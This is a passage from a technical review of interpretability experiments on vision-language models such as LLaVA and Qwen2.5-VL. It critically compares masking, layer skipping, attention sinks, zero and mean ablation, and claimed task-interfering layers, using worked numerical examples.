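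Hartman and colleagues also ran the model with an unrelated image for the first $n$ layers, then replaced its vision states at layer $n$ with those the correct image had produced at the same depth in a normal run. Accuracy began to fall only when they made the replacement at around layer 7 or later. They take this as further support for copying.

But the replacement states had already passed through the first $n$ layers and contained every update those layers make, so the replacement would work equally well even if the layers transformed the image completely. The experiment does show that the text tokens don't need the correct image until about layer 7. To test copying, the experimenter would have to insert the original, unprocessed vision tokens at layer $n$, as delayed insertion does. In the 7B model, this works at layer 4 and fails badly at layer 8, which suggests that the vision tokens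 need some of the updates in between. However, the text tokens also had no image during those layers, which may have contributed to the failure. Yuan and colleagues' freezing results also suggest that the vision tokens need these updates, since the layers they could freeze with the least harm to performance included 0, 2 and 3 but none from 4 to 11.

### Small changes that add up

In *Skip-It?*, their later paper on redundancy, Hartman and colleagues derive an upper limit for the error that builds up when vision tokens skip several layers. They assume that no skipped layer moves the vision states by more than $\epsilon$, and that taking the image away changes the text states by at most $\delta$ in any one layer. For insertion after $L$ layers,

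$$\|Y_{\text{true}} - Y_{\text{skip}}\| \le \mu\left[(L-1)\,\epsilon + \delta\,\frac{\lambda^{L}-1}{\lambda-1}\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ limits how much a layer can magnify an existing error in the text states, and $\mu$ does the same for all the remaining layers together. The vision part of the error grows linearly with the number of skipped layers, while the text part can grow exponentially. With $\lambda = 2$, the bracket is $3\epsilon + 15\delta$ for four layers and $7\epsilon + 255\delta$ for eight. The true error may be far below this limit, but the formula shows how cutting the text off from the image can matter more than skipping the updates.

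*Skip-It?* also reports the share of vision tokens that barely move in a layer, but this share predicts the result poorly too. On general questions, 97 percent of the vision tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B move by a cosine distance of less than 0.05 at layer 4, and 27 percent do at layer 8, which is consistent with where skipping starts to fail. The 13B model has almost the same percentages, but on Visual7W it loses only 8 points from insertion at layer 8, compared with 22 for the 7B model. Qwen2.5-VL loses 24 points from insertion at layer 4, even though 92 percent of its vision tokens stay within 0.05 there and the layer would therefore count as a copying head for most choices of $\epsilon$.

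The first four layers of LLaVA-1.5 barely change the direction of the vision tokens, so it is fair to describe them as copying. That can explain why skipping them does little harm, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between masking and skipping, because a layer that normally adds almost nothing should also be harmless to mask. Masking must somehow make these layers behave abnormally.

### Attention sinks

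One possible explanation is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention but passes on little content. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to collect can keep the weighted sum small by putting most of its weight on a token with a small value vector. Language models often use the first token of the prompt this way. Fan and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vision tokens that receive high attention regardless of the question also have much smaller value vectors than other tokens.

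Masking a sink removes little content, but the unused attention it received shifts to the remaining tokens. Suppose a question token gives 0.60 of its attention to the image, 0.30 to the first token and 0.10 to other text. Masking the image leaves a total of 0.40, so the softmax scales the remaining weights up by a factor of 2.5. The experimenter could instead use what Fan and colleagues call attention merging, which gathers the whole 0.60 on a single vision token and leaves the text weights unchanged.

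| Share of attention given to | Normal run | Image masked | Image attention merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60, all on one vision token |
| First token | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Other text | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If the first token's value vector is close to zero, raising its attention weight from 0.30 to 0.75 has little effect. The increase for the other text matters more, because the question token now receives two and a half times as much of that content as it did during training, even if the image contributed nothing. Merging avoids this problem but also withholds nearly everything that distinguishes one part of the image from another.

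How much masking disturbs the text depends on which other tokens can absorb the displaced attention. If the first token had held 0.39 and the other text 0.01, masking would raise the other text only to 0.025. In a real example, Fan and colleagues removed the visual sink tokens from one prompt. Those tokens had held about 0.053 of the attention in the third layer, and the sinks in the opening text gained about 0.051. Nearly all the displaced attention therefore moved to tokens that could absorb it harmlessly.

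Masking only part of the image should also be safer. In the invented example, if the image keeps half of its 0.60 share of attention, the other text's share rises from 0.10 to 0.14, rather than to 0.25 when the whole image is masked. Fan and colleagues masked 288 vision tokens in the shallow layers of both sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The average score over four benchmarks was 72.6 without masking, 72.6 with the first 288 tokens masked, and 72.4 with the last 288 masked. Masking the 90 percent of vision tokens that received the least attention lowered it to 71.5. No particular part of the image seems necessary in these layers, as long as some vision tokens remain.

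### Merging attention instead of removing it

Fan and colleagues compared masking with merging on GQA to separate the two effects of masking. The intact LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 61.95 percent on GQA. They count layers from 1.

| Layers | Attention blocked | Masked | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Text to image | 57.41 | 61.98 |
| 1–2 | Text to image, and image to image | 56.08 | 61.96 |
| 1–7 | Text to image | 57.18 | 61.51 |
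| 1–7 | Text to image, and image to image | 54.63 | 60.78 |

Masking text-to-image attention in the first seven layers lowers the score by 4.77 points, and merging recovers 4.33 of them. Also blocking attention between vision tokens increases the loss to 7.32 points, of which merging recovers 6.15. Most of the loss therefore comes from removing a place for attention to go. Someone who saw only the masking results would conclude that the early layers extract something important from the image.

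It hardly matters which vision token receives the merged weight in the first two layers, where tokens 1, 128, 288 and 576 gave GQA scores between 61.55 and 61.98. This is good evidence that the model does not need local details in those layers. It is weaker evidence that the model needs no image content there at all, because any single vision token may carry some of the gist of the image from the encoder. Merging onto a token from another photograph would be a stricter control. Hartman and colleagues' experiment with an unrelated image comes close to this, since the text tokens could attend to ordinary vision tokens with the wrong content, and the model performed well until about layer 7.

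In layers 9 to 15, masking text-to-image attention lowered GQA accuracy to 51.73 percent, and merging lowered it further, to 49.42 percent. If merging helped in the shallow layers only by leaving a route for image information, it should have helped here too. The comparison supports the view that the middle layers need specific content from the image, whereas the shallow layers mostly need some position to attend to.

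Some of the early image content may still matter. In a separate comparison of masking at different depths, Fan and colleagues list a GQA score of 61.5 for layers 1 to 7, which matches their result for merging, not masking. If the whole row comes from merging, then merging lowered the MME score from 1507.6 to 1411.2 and the TextVQA score from 58.2 to 56.8. These losses are small next to those from the middle layers, where MME fell to 722.6, but they don't support the claim that the early layers make no use of the image.

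A visual sink is needed mainly in the first layer. Masking all vision tokens in layer 1 lowered the average score from 72.6 to 65.2, while masking them in layers 2 to 7 lowered it only to 72.1. Fan and colleagues suggest that the opening text can take over as a sink from layer 2 onward. Because the value vectors of text and vision tokens follow very different patterns in layer 1, they infer that each kind of token needs its own sink there. Another possibility is that the opening text is not yet a strong sink in layer 1, so the displaced attention spreads over ordinary words.

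This result may explain part of an earlier finding. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the question from attending to the image in nine-layer windows of LLaVA-1.5-13B, they saw the largest drop in windows centred on layers 0 to 4, which are exactly the windows that include layer 0. A missing attention sink in the first layer would produce a drop in just these windows. It would also explain why blocking the many vision tokens outside the relevant objects caused most of the drop. Only a run with merged attention could show how much of the drop comes from blocking the transfer of general image information.

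Fan and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers work out the task from the text, while the vision tokens separately adapt from the encoder's format to that of the language model. When they decoded the state at the last position of the prompt, words related to the type of question appeared before any words related to the answer. For a question about how many cars were in the picture, "number" appeared at layer 10. This fits their account, but decoding cannot show that later layers use those words. Adaptation is also hard to reconcile with copying. If the first four layers of LLaVA-1.5 do adapt the vision tokens, the success of delayed insertion at layer 4 means that later layers can work with tokens that missed this step.

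### Image keys that barely depend on the image

In early layers, the keys of the vision tokens can be nearly the same for every picture. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested this in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has 28 layers. The attention heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values. For each of the 112 sets, the study measured how much the vision tokens' keys varied across 1,000 photographs. The results formed two clusters, and the researchers called the sets in the cluster with less variation input-agnostic. These were all 16 sets in the first four layers, 4 of 16 in the next four layers, 8 of 40 in the middle ten and 14 of 40 in the last ten.

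They then used attention knockout to stop text tokens from attending to the image through the input-agnostic sets, and left attention to text unchanged apart from the usual rescaling. The table gives the F1 score on POPE.

| Layers where input-agnostic image keys are blocked | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 87.9 |
| Early | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| Middle | 77.9 | 82.4 |
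| Late | 81.2 | 89.2 |

In the first four layers of LLaVA-OneVision, all the keys are input-agnostic, so this intervention blocks every route from the image to the text. It is therefore close to ordinary masking, and the 13-point loss confirms that masking early layers can seriously harm a newer model. Liu and colleagues suggest that these keys help the model gather context that stays consistent across inputs.

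The result also fits a missing sink, since keys that don't vary with the picture would be well suited to absorbing a steady share of attention. But information could still pass through heads with constant keys, because the values can differ. A head can attend to the same positions in every photograph and still collect different content from each. Merging the attention within the same heads, or swapping in values from another picture, would distinguish between these possibilities.

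Blocking the input-agnostic keys in the late layers improved both models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to artefacts in the corresponding values, and in LLaVA-OneVision they checked it by blocking the same number of other keys in the late layers. The F1 score was 77.4 when they blocked input-dependent keys and 78.6 when they blocked randomly chosen ones, compared with 81.2 for the input-agnostic keys. They report no such control for the early layers, where they also blocked more keys (20, compared with 14), so the 13-point loss there cannot be attributed to the keys being input-agnostic.

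### What could cause the gap

Missing sinks explain much of the damage from early masking, but they cannot by themselves explain why masking does worse than skipping. In Hartman and colleagues' formulas, text tokens cannot attend to the image in the first $k$ layers under either method. In the invented example, a question token that normally gives 0.60 of its attention to the image has to redistribute it, and its attention to the other text rises to 0.25 under both methods. As long as the text keeps the same position numbers, its hidden states after layer $k$ should be identical in the two runs. Any gap in accuracy must then come from the vision tokens, the position numbers or the code. Hartman and colleagues did not separate these causes, so any choice between them is an inference.

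The disagreement probably comes from the vision tokens themselves. Skipping delivers them to layer $k$ exactly as they left the connector, while masking sends them through the early layers with their attention disturbed, and each layer adds the result to their states. Hartman and colleagues compared hidden states with those of the normal run and found much lower similarity under masking. Low similarity alone does not establish the irrecoverable loss of visual information that they describe, because the residual connection still carries the original vision state. The later layers may only be unable to extract it from among the unusual additions.

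Sinks could still matter here, but for the vision tokens rather than the text. Suppose a vision token normally gives 0.90 of its attention to the first token of the prompt, which has a value vector near zero, and 0.10 to itself. If the mask lets it attend only to itself, its weight on itself rises to 1, and its own value vector enters its state at ten times the usual strength. After four layers of this, the states of all 576 vision tokens could be far from those the later layers were trained on. Skipping avoids this problem because the vision tokens compute no attention in the skipped layers.

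Results from other groups partly fit this explanation. Palacios and colleagues found almost no gap between masking and skipping in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their mask stopped the text from attending to the image without disturbing the vision tokens' own updates. Fan and colleagues found that cutting vision tokens off from one another in layers 1 to 7 lowered the GQA score by another 2.55 points, or 0.73 points with merging. These drops are much too small to account for gaps of 18 and 41 points. The size of the effect may depend on whether the vision tokens can still attend to the opening text, which would give them an attention sink. Blocking attention "to and from" the vision tokens could remove that sink as well.

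Position numbering could also give skipping an advantage. If the skipped run renumbers the text, the question directly follows the opening text in the first $k$ layers, as in the ordinary text the language model was trained on. The masked run usually keeps the gap of 576 positions. Hartman and colleagues mention only that skipping may interfere with position encodings, and do not say which numbering they used. They evidently see this interference as a possible disadvantage of skipping, but closing the gap might equally help the model process the text without an image.

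When Fan and colleagues masked the image in layer 1 alone, scores fell by 7.4 points on average, which they attribute to the missing sink. Skipping four layers also removes the image from layer 1, but it lowered the 7B model's score by 3 points and didn't lower the 13B model's. The two results may differ because they come from different benchmarks. If not, something in the skipped run makes the missing sink less harmful, and closer position numbers are a plausible cause.

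An experimenter can remove this uncertainty by keeping the original position numbers or by filling the empty places. Choraria and colleagues point out that position numbers must stay consistent when a prompt is split and rejoined, at least where text and other inputs alternate. *DeepStack* (2024) describes a version of late insertion that keeps the sequence length the same by using zero vectors in place of the vision tokens until the chosen layer. The zero vectors might also act as an attention sink, because a zero key gives an attention score of zero, which still receives some weight in the softmax, while a zero value passes on nothing. In Phi-3, a language model with 32 layers, performance varied by an acceptable amount when the vision tokens entered before the eighth layer. However, there was no masked run for comparison, so this result doesn't show whether the placeholders helped.

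The code may affect the results as much as the method does. If a mask blocks a vision token from every token including itself, the softmax has nothing to normalise and its result is undefined. Programs often avoid this by adding a very large negative number to the blocked attention scores instead of minus infinity. When every score in a row receives that number, rounding removes the differences between them, and the token may attend equally to everything the experimenter meant to block. Some software also calculates position numbers by counting the tokens that a mask leaves visible, so changing the mask can change the question's position numbers without the experimenter noticing. The formula for the masked run does not show how Hartman and colleagues handled either case.

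This is worth checking because their masking effect is so large. Masking four layers removed about 64 percent of the 7B model's advantage over guessing on Visual7W. In the harshest comparable test by Fan and colleagues, masking seven layers removed about a third of what the image adds on GQA. Choraria and colleagues observed that masking works worse than skipping in trained models, but this is not fully independent support because the two groups share several members and may share code.

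An experimenter could locate the cause by running the model with the early layers masked, then replacing the vision states at layer $k$ with the original ones from the connector, while keeping the same position numbers as in the skipped run. According to the formulas, this run and the skipped run should give identical answers. If accuracy rose from 37.0 to 54.9 percent in the 7B model, damaged vision states would explain the whole gap. If it stayed low, the text states must already differ, and the next step would be to look for an error in the mask. Repeating the masked run with the opening text visible to the vision tokens would show whether a missing sink caused the damage.

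## Zeroing or averaging what a layer computes

To ablate a component, such as the attention block or the MLP of one layer, the experimenter runs the model normally up to that component, then replaces its output with a value that carries little or no information about the input. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the information that was removed. If the answer changes, the model may have needed it, or the replacement itself may have disturbed the later layers.

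### Choosing a replacement

A layer normally adds an attention output $a$ and an MLP output $f$ to the state of each token. Ablating the attention block puts a replacement $r$ in place of $a$:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + r_i + f_i^{\ell}$$

The MLP then computes $f$ from the altered state, so its output usually changes too. Ablating the MLP leaves $a$ alone and replaces $f$.

| Replacement | How the experimenter obtains it | What it keeps of the original output |
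|---|---|---|
| Zero | No measurement needed | Nothing |
| Average over tokens | Average the output over the tokens of the same prompt | The general content of this image and question |
| Dataset mean | Average over the tokens of many prompts | What all tokens have in common |
| Mean per modality | Average vision tokens and text tokens separately | What each kind of token has in common |
| Optimal constant | Search for the constant that changes the model's answers least | Any constant part that later layers use |

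The average over tokens still depends on the picture, so using it tests whether the model needs the differences between tokens. The other four replacements contain nothing specific to the picture. Zero is the simplest, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is an arbitrary value for a model and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

### A constant that later layers need

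An invented example with two numbers shows how zero and the mean can disagree. Suppose an attention block adds (4, 1) to a token's state if the shirt is yellow and (4, −1) if it is blue. The first number is an offset, the same for every picture. Earlier layers have already stored the colour in the second number, so the state before the block is (0, 2) for yellow and (0, −2) for blue. A later layer takes the new state $(u_1, u_2)$ and computes

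$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; u_1 - 3)\cdot u_2$$

The model answers "Yellow" if the score is positive and "Blue" if it is negative. The first number works as a switch, much like the part of a LLaMA model's MLP that scales another part up or down.

| Output of the block for a yellow shirt | State after the block | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: (4, 1) | (4, 3) | 3 |
| Zero: (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Mean over both colours: (4, 0) | (4, 2) | 2 |

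For a blue shirt the second number and the score change sign. Zeroing the block's output gives a score of 0 for both colours, so the model can only guess. Replacing the output with its mean lets the model answer every question correctly. The block supplies an offset that the model needs and a third of the colour signal, which the model can do without. An experimenter who tried only zeroing would wrongly conclude that the block finds the colour of the shirt.

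*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes an attention head's output as its mean plus a variation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two methods should therefore agree when the mean is close to zero, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this in text-only models. In five models whose average activations were almost zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages often differ clearly from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

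In a VLM, vision tokens and text tokens may also need different offsets. Suppose the block in the example adds 4 to the first number of vision tokens and −2 to that of text tokens. If the dataset contains equally many of each, the joint mean is 1, which is below the threshold of 3 and would switch off the later layer just as zero does. Using a separate mean for each token type avoids this problem.

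A mean can also be a value that the component never produces. In the example, the second number is always 1 or −1, and its mean is 0. This does no harm here, but the mean would change the answer too if a later layer treated 0 as a sign that the picture contains no shirt.

### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. "Deletion" is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in a state it never reached in training. An experimenter who wants to know what the component contributed should measure only deletion.

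To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the intact model's output for input $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can do less damage than $a^*$. A replacement drawn at random, independently of the input, can't either, because its expected damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than $a^*$. All these replacements delete the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of $a^*$ to spoofing.

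Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zeroing and 33 percent as much as using the mean. By this measure, most of the effect of either standard method came from the replacement value. The methods also ranked components differently. They compared each method with a more careful one, which replaces a component's output with its output for the same sentence with other names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for the mean and 0.91 for the optimal constant. A layer profile compares layers, so errors in the ranking could change its shape.

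Finding $a^*$ takes a separate optimisation for every component, whereas finding the mean takes only a set of normal runs. The mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the component and the experimenter measures squared error, but neither condition usually holds. The search also fits the constant to the task. If most answers on a benchmark are "Yes", the best constant may push the model towards "Yes". So if optimal ablation does little damage, this shows that the model doesn't need input-specific information from the component, though the component may still supply a useful constant.

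Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, saw a related problem when they corrupted prompts by either adding random noise to the embeddings of important words or swapping those words for similar ones. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, the layers that seemed most important stood out two to five times more strongly with noise than with swaps. In GPT-2 small, noise also disrupted certain attention heads, reducing the share of their attention on the correct name from 0.58 to 0.26, with 0.21 on the other name. Zhang and Nanda did not compare zeroing with mean ablation, but they extend their warning to any ablation that puts a model in a state unlike those it met in training.

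### Layers that seem to get in the way

Ablation can also raise accuracy. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the weights of one attention block at a time to zero and tested the model on many separate tasks. Zeroing the right block in LLaVA-Next-8B improved results by more than 5 percent on 54.1 percent of the tasks in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 75.6 percent. Liu and colleagues call such blocks task-interfering layers and suggest that training on many tasks forces each layer into a compromise that can hurt performance on a particular task.

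The idea is plausible. Li and Janson describe the same possibility in general terms, noting that a model may lose some accuracy on one kind of input in becoming more accurate on others. However, the experiment provides little evidence about vision in particular, because zeroing an attention block stops text tokens from exchanging information with one another as well as from reading the image. Skipping a layer only for vision tokens leaves the exchange between text tokens in place.

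Liu and colleagues left the MLPs out of their main experiments. In the main text they report that zeroing even one MLP leads to catastrophic losses and often incoherent answers, but their detailed results are milder. Accuracy collapsed when they intervened on the MLP of an early layer or the last layer. For most layers in between, the intervention did little harm and brought no notable gains.

As a check, Liu and colleagues repeated the attention experiment with uniform scaling, which sets every weight in the block to $1/N$, where $N$ is the first dimension of the weight matrix. The accuracies under the two methods correlated strongly on all six benchmarks, and they conclude that interfering layers are a property of the model, not of the method.

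This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, for two reasons. First, uniform scaling is probably very close to zeroing. With equal weights, each number in a query, key or value is proportional to the average of the numbers in the token's state. If these 4,096 numbers have a typical size of 1 and random signs, their average is about 1/64. The attention scores are then all close to zero, so each token takes a nearly even average over the tokens it can see, but the values being averaged are also close to zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for text-only models, where replacing weights with their overall mean had nearly the same effect as zeroing them.

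The second reason is that Liu and colleagues correlated accuracies instead of changes in accuracy. Accuracy is high on easy tasks and low on hard ones whichever layer is missing, so the two methods' accuracies would correlate even if their effects on individual layers were unrelated. For example, if tasks differed in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 points and each method added independent noise with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, the correlation would still be 0.91.

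### The best of 32 layers under pure noise

MMMU's 900 validation questions cover 30 subjects, with 30 questions each. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so two more right answers are enough for a gain of over five points. If "5 percent" means a relative gain, one is often enough. (A share of 54.1 percent does not fit 30 tasks. It fits 20 out of 37, which may be the 30 subjects, the six broader fields they belong to and the overall score.)

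Liu and colleagues counted a task if any layer produced the gain, and they measured the gain on the same questions they used to find the layer. LLaVA-Next-8B has 32 layers, so each task had 32 chances to qualify. Even if no layer truly helped or hurt, zeroing one would still turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, with equal probability. The table gives the chance of gaining at least two questions out of 30 under this assumption.

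| Average number of answers that change between right and wrong | One given layer | Best of 8 independent layers | Best of 32 independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 15% | 49% |
| 1 | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 13% | 68% | 99% |

One or two changed answers per layer is realistic. The pruning by Fan and colleagues switched 1.4 of every 30 GQA answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. MMMU is harder, so the model is probably less sure of its answers and more of them would change. If each layer changed two answers on average, the best of 32 layers would be expected to gain three questions, or 10 points, even if no layer had a real effect.

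The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because answers to the same uncertain questions will tend to change whichever layer is removed. The column for eight layers roughly allows for this. The chances would also be lower if removing some layers does real harm. Even so, noise could easily produce shares of 54 and 76 percent, so they can't establish that interfering layers are common.

Noise alone does not easily explain why zeroing MLPs in the middle layers produced no gains. If this changed as many answers as zeroing attention blocks did, the best MLP ablations should also have produced gains by chance. Zeroing MLPs may lower accuracy slightly on average, which would hide lucky gains, or the attention blocks may really differ from the MLPs.

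Liu and colleagues also found that similar tasks respond similarly to the removal of each layer. They described each task by its 32 changes in accuracy, one per layer, and grouped tasks whose changes correlated. One group contains arithmetic, algebra and geometry, as their account would predict, but also a task about cities. Another contains tasks on maths, image emotion, public health and magnets. Some of the similarity could come from shared questions, since MMStar, one of the six benchmarks, collects questions from other datasets.

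### Gains on questions held out from the search

A fair test must choose the layer on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. Liu and colleagues do this with TaLo (Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout). It takes 10, 15 or 20 questions with known answers from a task, zeroes each attention block in turn and selects the one whose removal raises accuracy most. If several blocks tie, or none helps, it adds more questions. If that fails, it takes the highest of the remaining candidates. The model then answers the test questions without the selected block. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

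| Questions used to choose the layer | LLaVA-Next-8B, ten tasks | Qwen2-VL-2B, the same ten tasks | InternVL2-26B, eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3.9 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| 15 | +5.4 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| 20 | +2.7 | −0.3 | not reported |

LLaVA-Next improved in 27 of its 30 comparisons, but the three rows are not separate confirmations because they reuse largely the same test questions. A better-informed choice of layer should also give larger gains, yet the average gain for LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL was smallest when 20 questions were used to choose the layer.

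The largest gains come from very small test sets. The web page for *Do All Individual Layers Help?* reports a gain of 16.6 points for Qwen2-VL on questions about maps. The percentages fit a test set of 42 questions, so the gain is seven questions. Without the map task, Qwen2-VL's average change with 15 questions would be −0.3 points. LLaVA-Next's largest gain, 10.4 points on physical geography, fits three questions out of 29.

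The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the benefit of removing layers. Liu and colleagues focused on tasks where the intact model did poorly, after finding that removing a layer never helped on some others. A low score is partly bad luck, so changing some answers will tend to raise it. On the map questions, the intact LLaVA-Next scored 14 to 17 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Zeroing a layer raised this to between 17 and 26 percent, which could mean only that the model's answers became more random. If the earlier search over layers included the test questions, choosing tasks by its results would also have favoured tasks with lucky gains on those questions.

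MMStar gives a better estimate, because Liu and colleagues report all six of its categories for LLaVA-Next, and the percentages are consistent with about 210 test questions in each. Changes ranged from −3.8 to +3.8 points, with an average of +0.3. If zeroing a layer switches a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of this average is about 0.9 points, so the average is indistinguishable from zero. Uniform scaling gave an average of −0.5 on the same categories. The two interventions are so similar that this difference probably depends mostly on which layers happened to be selected using the ten questions.

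Some interfering layers may still exist. On MMStar's reasoning questions about particular objects, LLaVA-Next gained about ten correct answers out of 230 to 240 questions with each of the three sizes of question set used to choose the layer. If a tenth of the answers changed, a gain of ten would be about two standard deviations. Liu and colleagues also redrew the selection questions 50 times for this task and for maths, and the chosen layer usually fell within a narrow range. Both results are suggestive, and a test on several hundred new questions, with the layer fixed in advance, could confirm them.

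### Separate averages for vision and text

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, used mean ablation to find out where vision tokens need processing of their own. They replaced the outputs of all seven weight matrices in a layer, four in the attention block and three in the MLP. For matrix $m$ in layer $\ell$ and token type $s$ (image or text), the replacement is

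$$\mu_{\ell,m,s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_s^{(n)}|}\sum_{t \in P_s^{(n)}} a_{\ell,m}^{(n)}(t)$$

where $P_s^{(n)}$ is the set of positions of that type in example $n$ and $a$ is the normal output. The formula first averages within each example and then over $N = 100$ examples, so a large image with many tokens counts no more than a small one.

When the vision tokens receive these means, the layer adds the same two vectors to every one of them:

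$$V^{\ell} = V^{\ell-1} + \mu_{\text{att}} + \mu_{\text{MLP}}$$

Each token therefore keeps what distinguishes it from the others, as it does under freezing, which leaves out the two constant vectors.

Mean ablation also affects the text tokens. In an ablated layer, all vision tokens have the same value vector, and their keys differ only by the rotation that encodes position, so the text tokens can't get information specific to the image from them. But the text tokens can still attend to the image positions and receive an average value, which they can't do when the image is masked. Mean ablation should therefore avoid much of the harm from displaced attention, though an average key may not attract the same share of attention as the original keys. With zeroing, the image positions can still absorb some attention, like the zero vectors in *DeepStack*, but they add nothing to the text tokens.

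Chowdhury and colleagues applied mean ablation to cumulatively more layers, working forward from the first layer and backward from the last, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two LLaVA-Next models. On POPE, ScienceQA and WhatsUp (a test of spatial relations), ablating the vision tokens in many early or many late layers had little effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell much more once the ablation reached the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, the sensitive layers are roughly 14 to 21, counted from 0. Replacing the outputs for text tokens reduced accuracy at almost every layer.

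This agrees with the skipping experiments of Palacios and colleagues, who found the greatest sensitivity around layer 16 of 36 in OneVision-4B. The two methods remove nearly the same image-specific computation but leave different constants in its place, so the middle band does not seem to depend on which constant is used.

### What the means cost on each benchmark

To save computation, Chowdhury and colleagues then applied the means permanently in layers that seemed safe. For each benchmark, they used 100 validation questions to find how far each sweep could go before accuracy fell by more than a chosen tolerance. They then combined the early layers from one sweep with the late layers from the other. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the full test sets.

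| Benchmark | Intact model | 1% tolerance | 3% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsUp, COCO-QA part | 84.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| WhatsUp, VG-QA part | 83.9 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| POPE | 87.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| ScienceQA | 75.2 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| GQA | 60.0 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| TextVQA | 77.3 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| CV-Bench | 69.6 | 67.8 | 63.9 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 77.1 | 76.8 | 76.0 |

With a tolerance of 1 percent, accuracy on ScienceQA should fall by less than one point, but it fell by almost ten. On GQA, it fell by nearly six. These test sets have 2,017 and 12,378 questions, so the drops are too large to be due to chance.

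The search for safe layers has the same weakness as the search for interfering ones. On 100 questions, a loss of 1 percent is less than one question, and choosing the largest acceptable set of layers will favour sets that did well on those questions by chance. The selection rule also tests the early and late layers separately, but two sets that are harmless alone can do damage together, for instance if the late layers normally make up for something missing from the early ones.

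The method found hardly any layers to ablate for TextVQA, so the small loss there does not mean that reading text needs few layers. At the 1 percent tolerance, it saved only 3 percent of the computation on TextVQA, compared with 56 percent on the first part of WhatsUp. Shi and colleagues likewise found that reading text depends on vision tokens in later layers than recognising objects does.

Chowdhury and colleagues also report results at a 5 percent tolerance, but at least some of those numbers are probably wrong. TextVQA accuracy drops from 72.5 percent at the 3 percent setting to 18.2 percent at the 5 percent setting, although both settings use the same amount of computation to three digits. The eight scores at 5 percent average 59.0, whereas a separate comparison of tolerances gives an average of 70.6 at 7 percent.

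A little training reversed much of the damage in LLaVA-Next-7B. At the 3 percent tolerance, its TextVQA score had fallen from 60.1 to 52.4 percent. Chowdhury and colleagues trained small additional weight matrices on 100 examples with the means in place, and the score rose to 58.9. On CV-Bench it rose from 50.6 to 62.8, above the intact model's 59.8. The intact model had no such training, so part of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's style of question. But the recovery on TextVQA suggests that some of the loss came from a mismatch between the means and the later layers, which training could repair.

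### Zero against the mean in a VLM

Chowdhury and colleagues compared four replacements for the vision tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-3B: the image mean, zero, random noise and the activation of a randomly chosen real vision token. They used the forward sweep on WhatsUp, POPE and ScienceQA. The mean preserved accuracy most consistently in the early layers. Zero and noise reduced accuracy more from the start, especially on ScienceQA. The real token sometimes did as well as the mean, but its results varied with the token drawn.

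Replacing the outputs with zero or with their mean removes everything in them that is specific to the picture. Zeroing also removes the constant part, so losing that part must cause the additional damage, as in the two-number example. The experiment does not show which constant matters, which could be the vectors added to the vision tokens or the average keys and values that the text tokens read.

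The constant seems to be much the same for all pictures. Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the means from 1, 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 examples, and the sweeps had a similar shape for every sample size. With one example, the replacement is an average over the vision tokens of a single unrelated picture.

This may explain why Qwen2.5-VL lost 24 points on general questions when Hartman and colleagues inserted its vision tokens at layer 4. The loss suggested that the model needs its first layers to process the image, but delayed insertion also removes the constant part of those layers' output. If Qwen2.5-VL still performs well when the output of the same layers is replaced with its mean, much of the loss may come from the missing constant rather than from missing image analysis. The two studies used different questions, so this remains a guess until someone runs both interventions on the same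 set.

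## Swapping in states from another image

Patching replaces a model's states with those from a run on another image, whereas ablation replaces them with uninformative values. If the answer changes to the one that fits the other image, this shows that the replaced states can carry the answer, while ablation shows only that the model does worse without them.

### One patch, step by step

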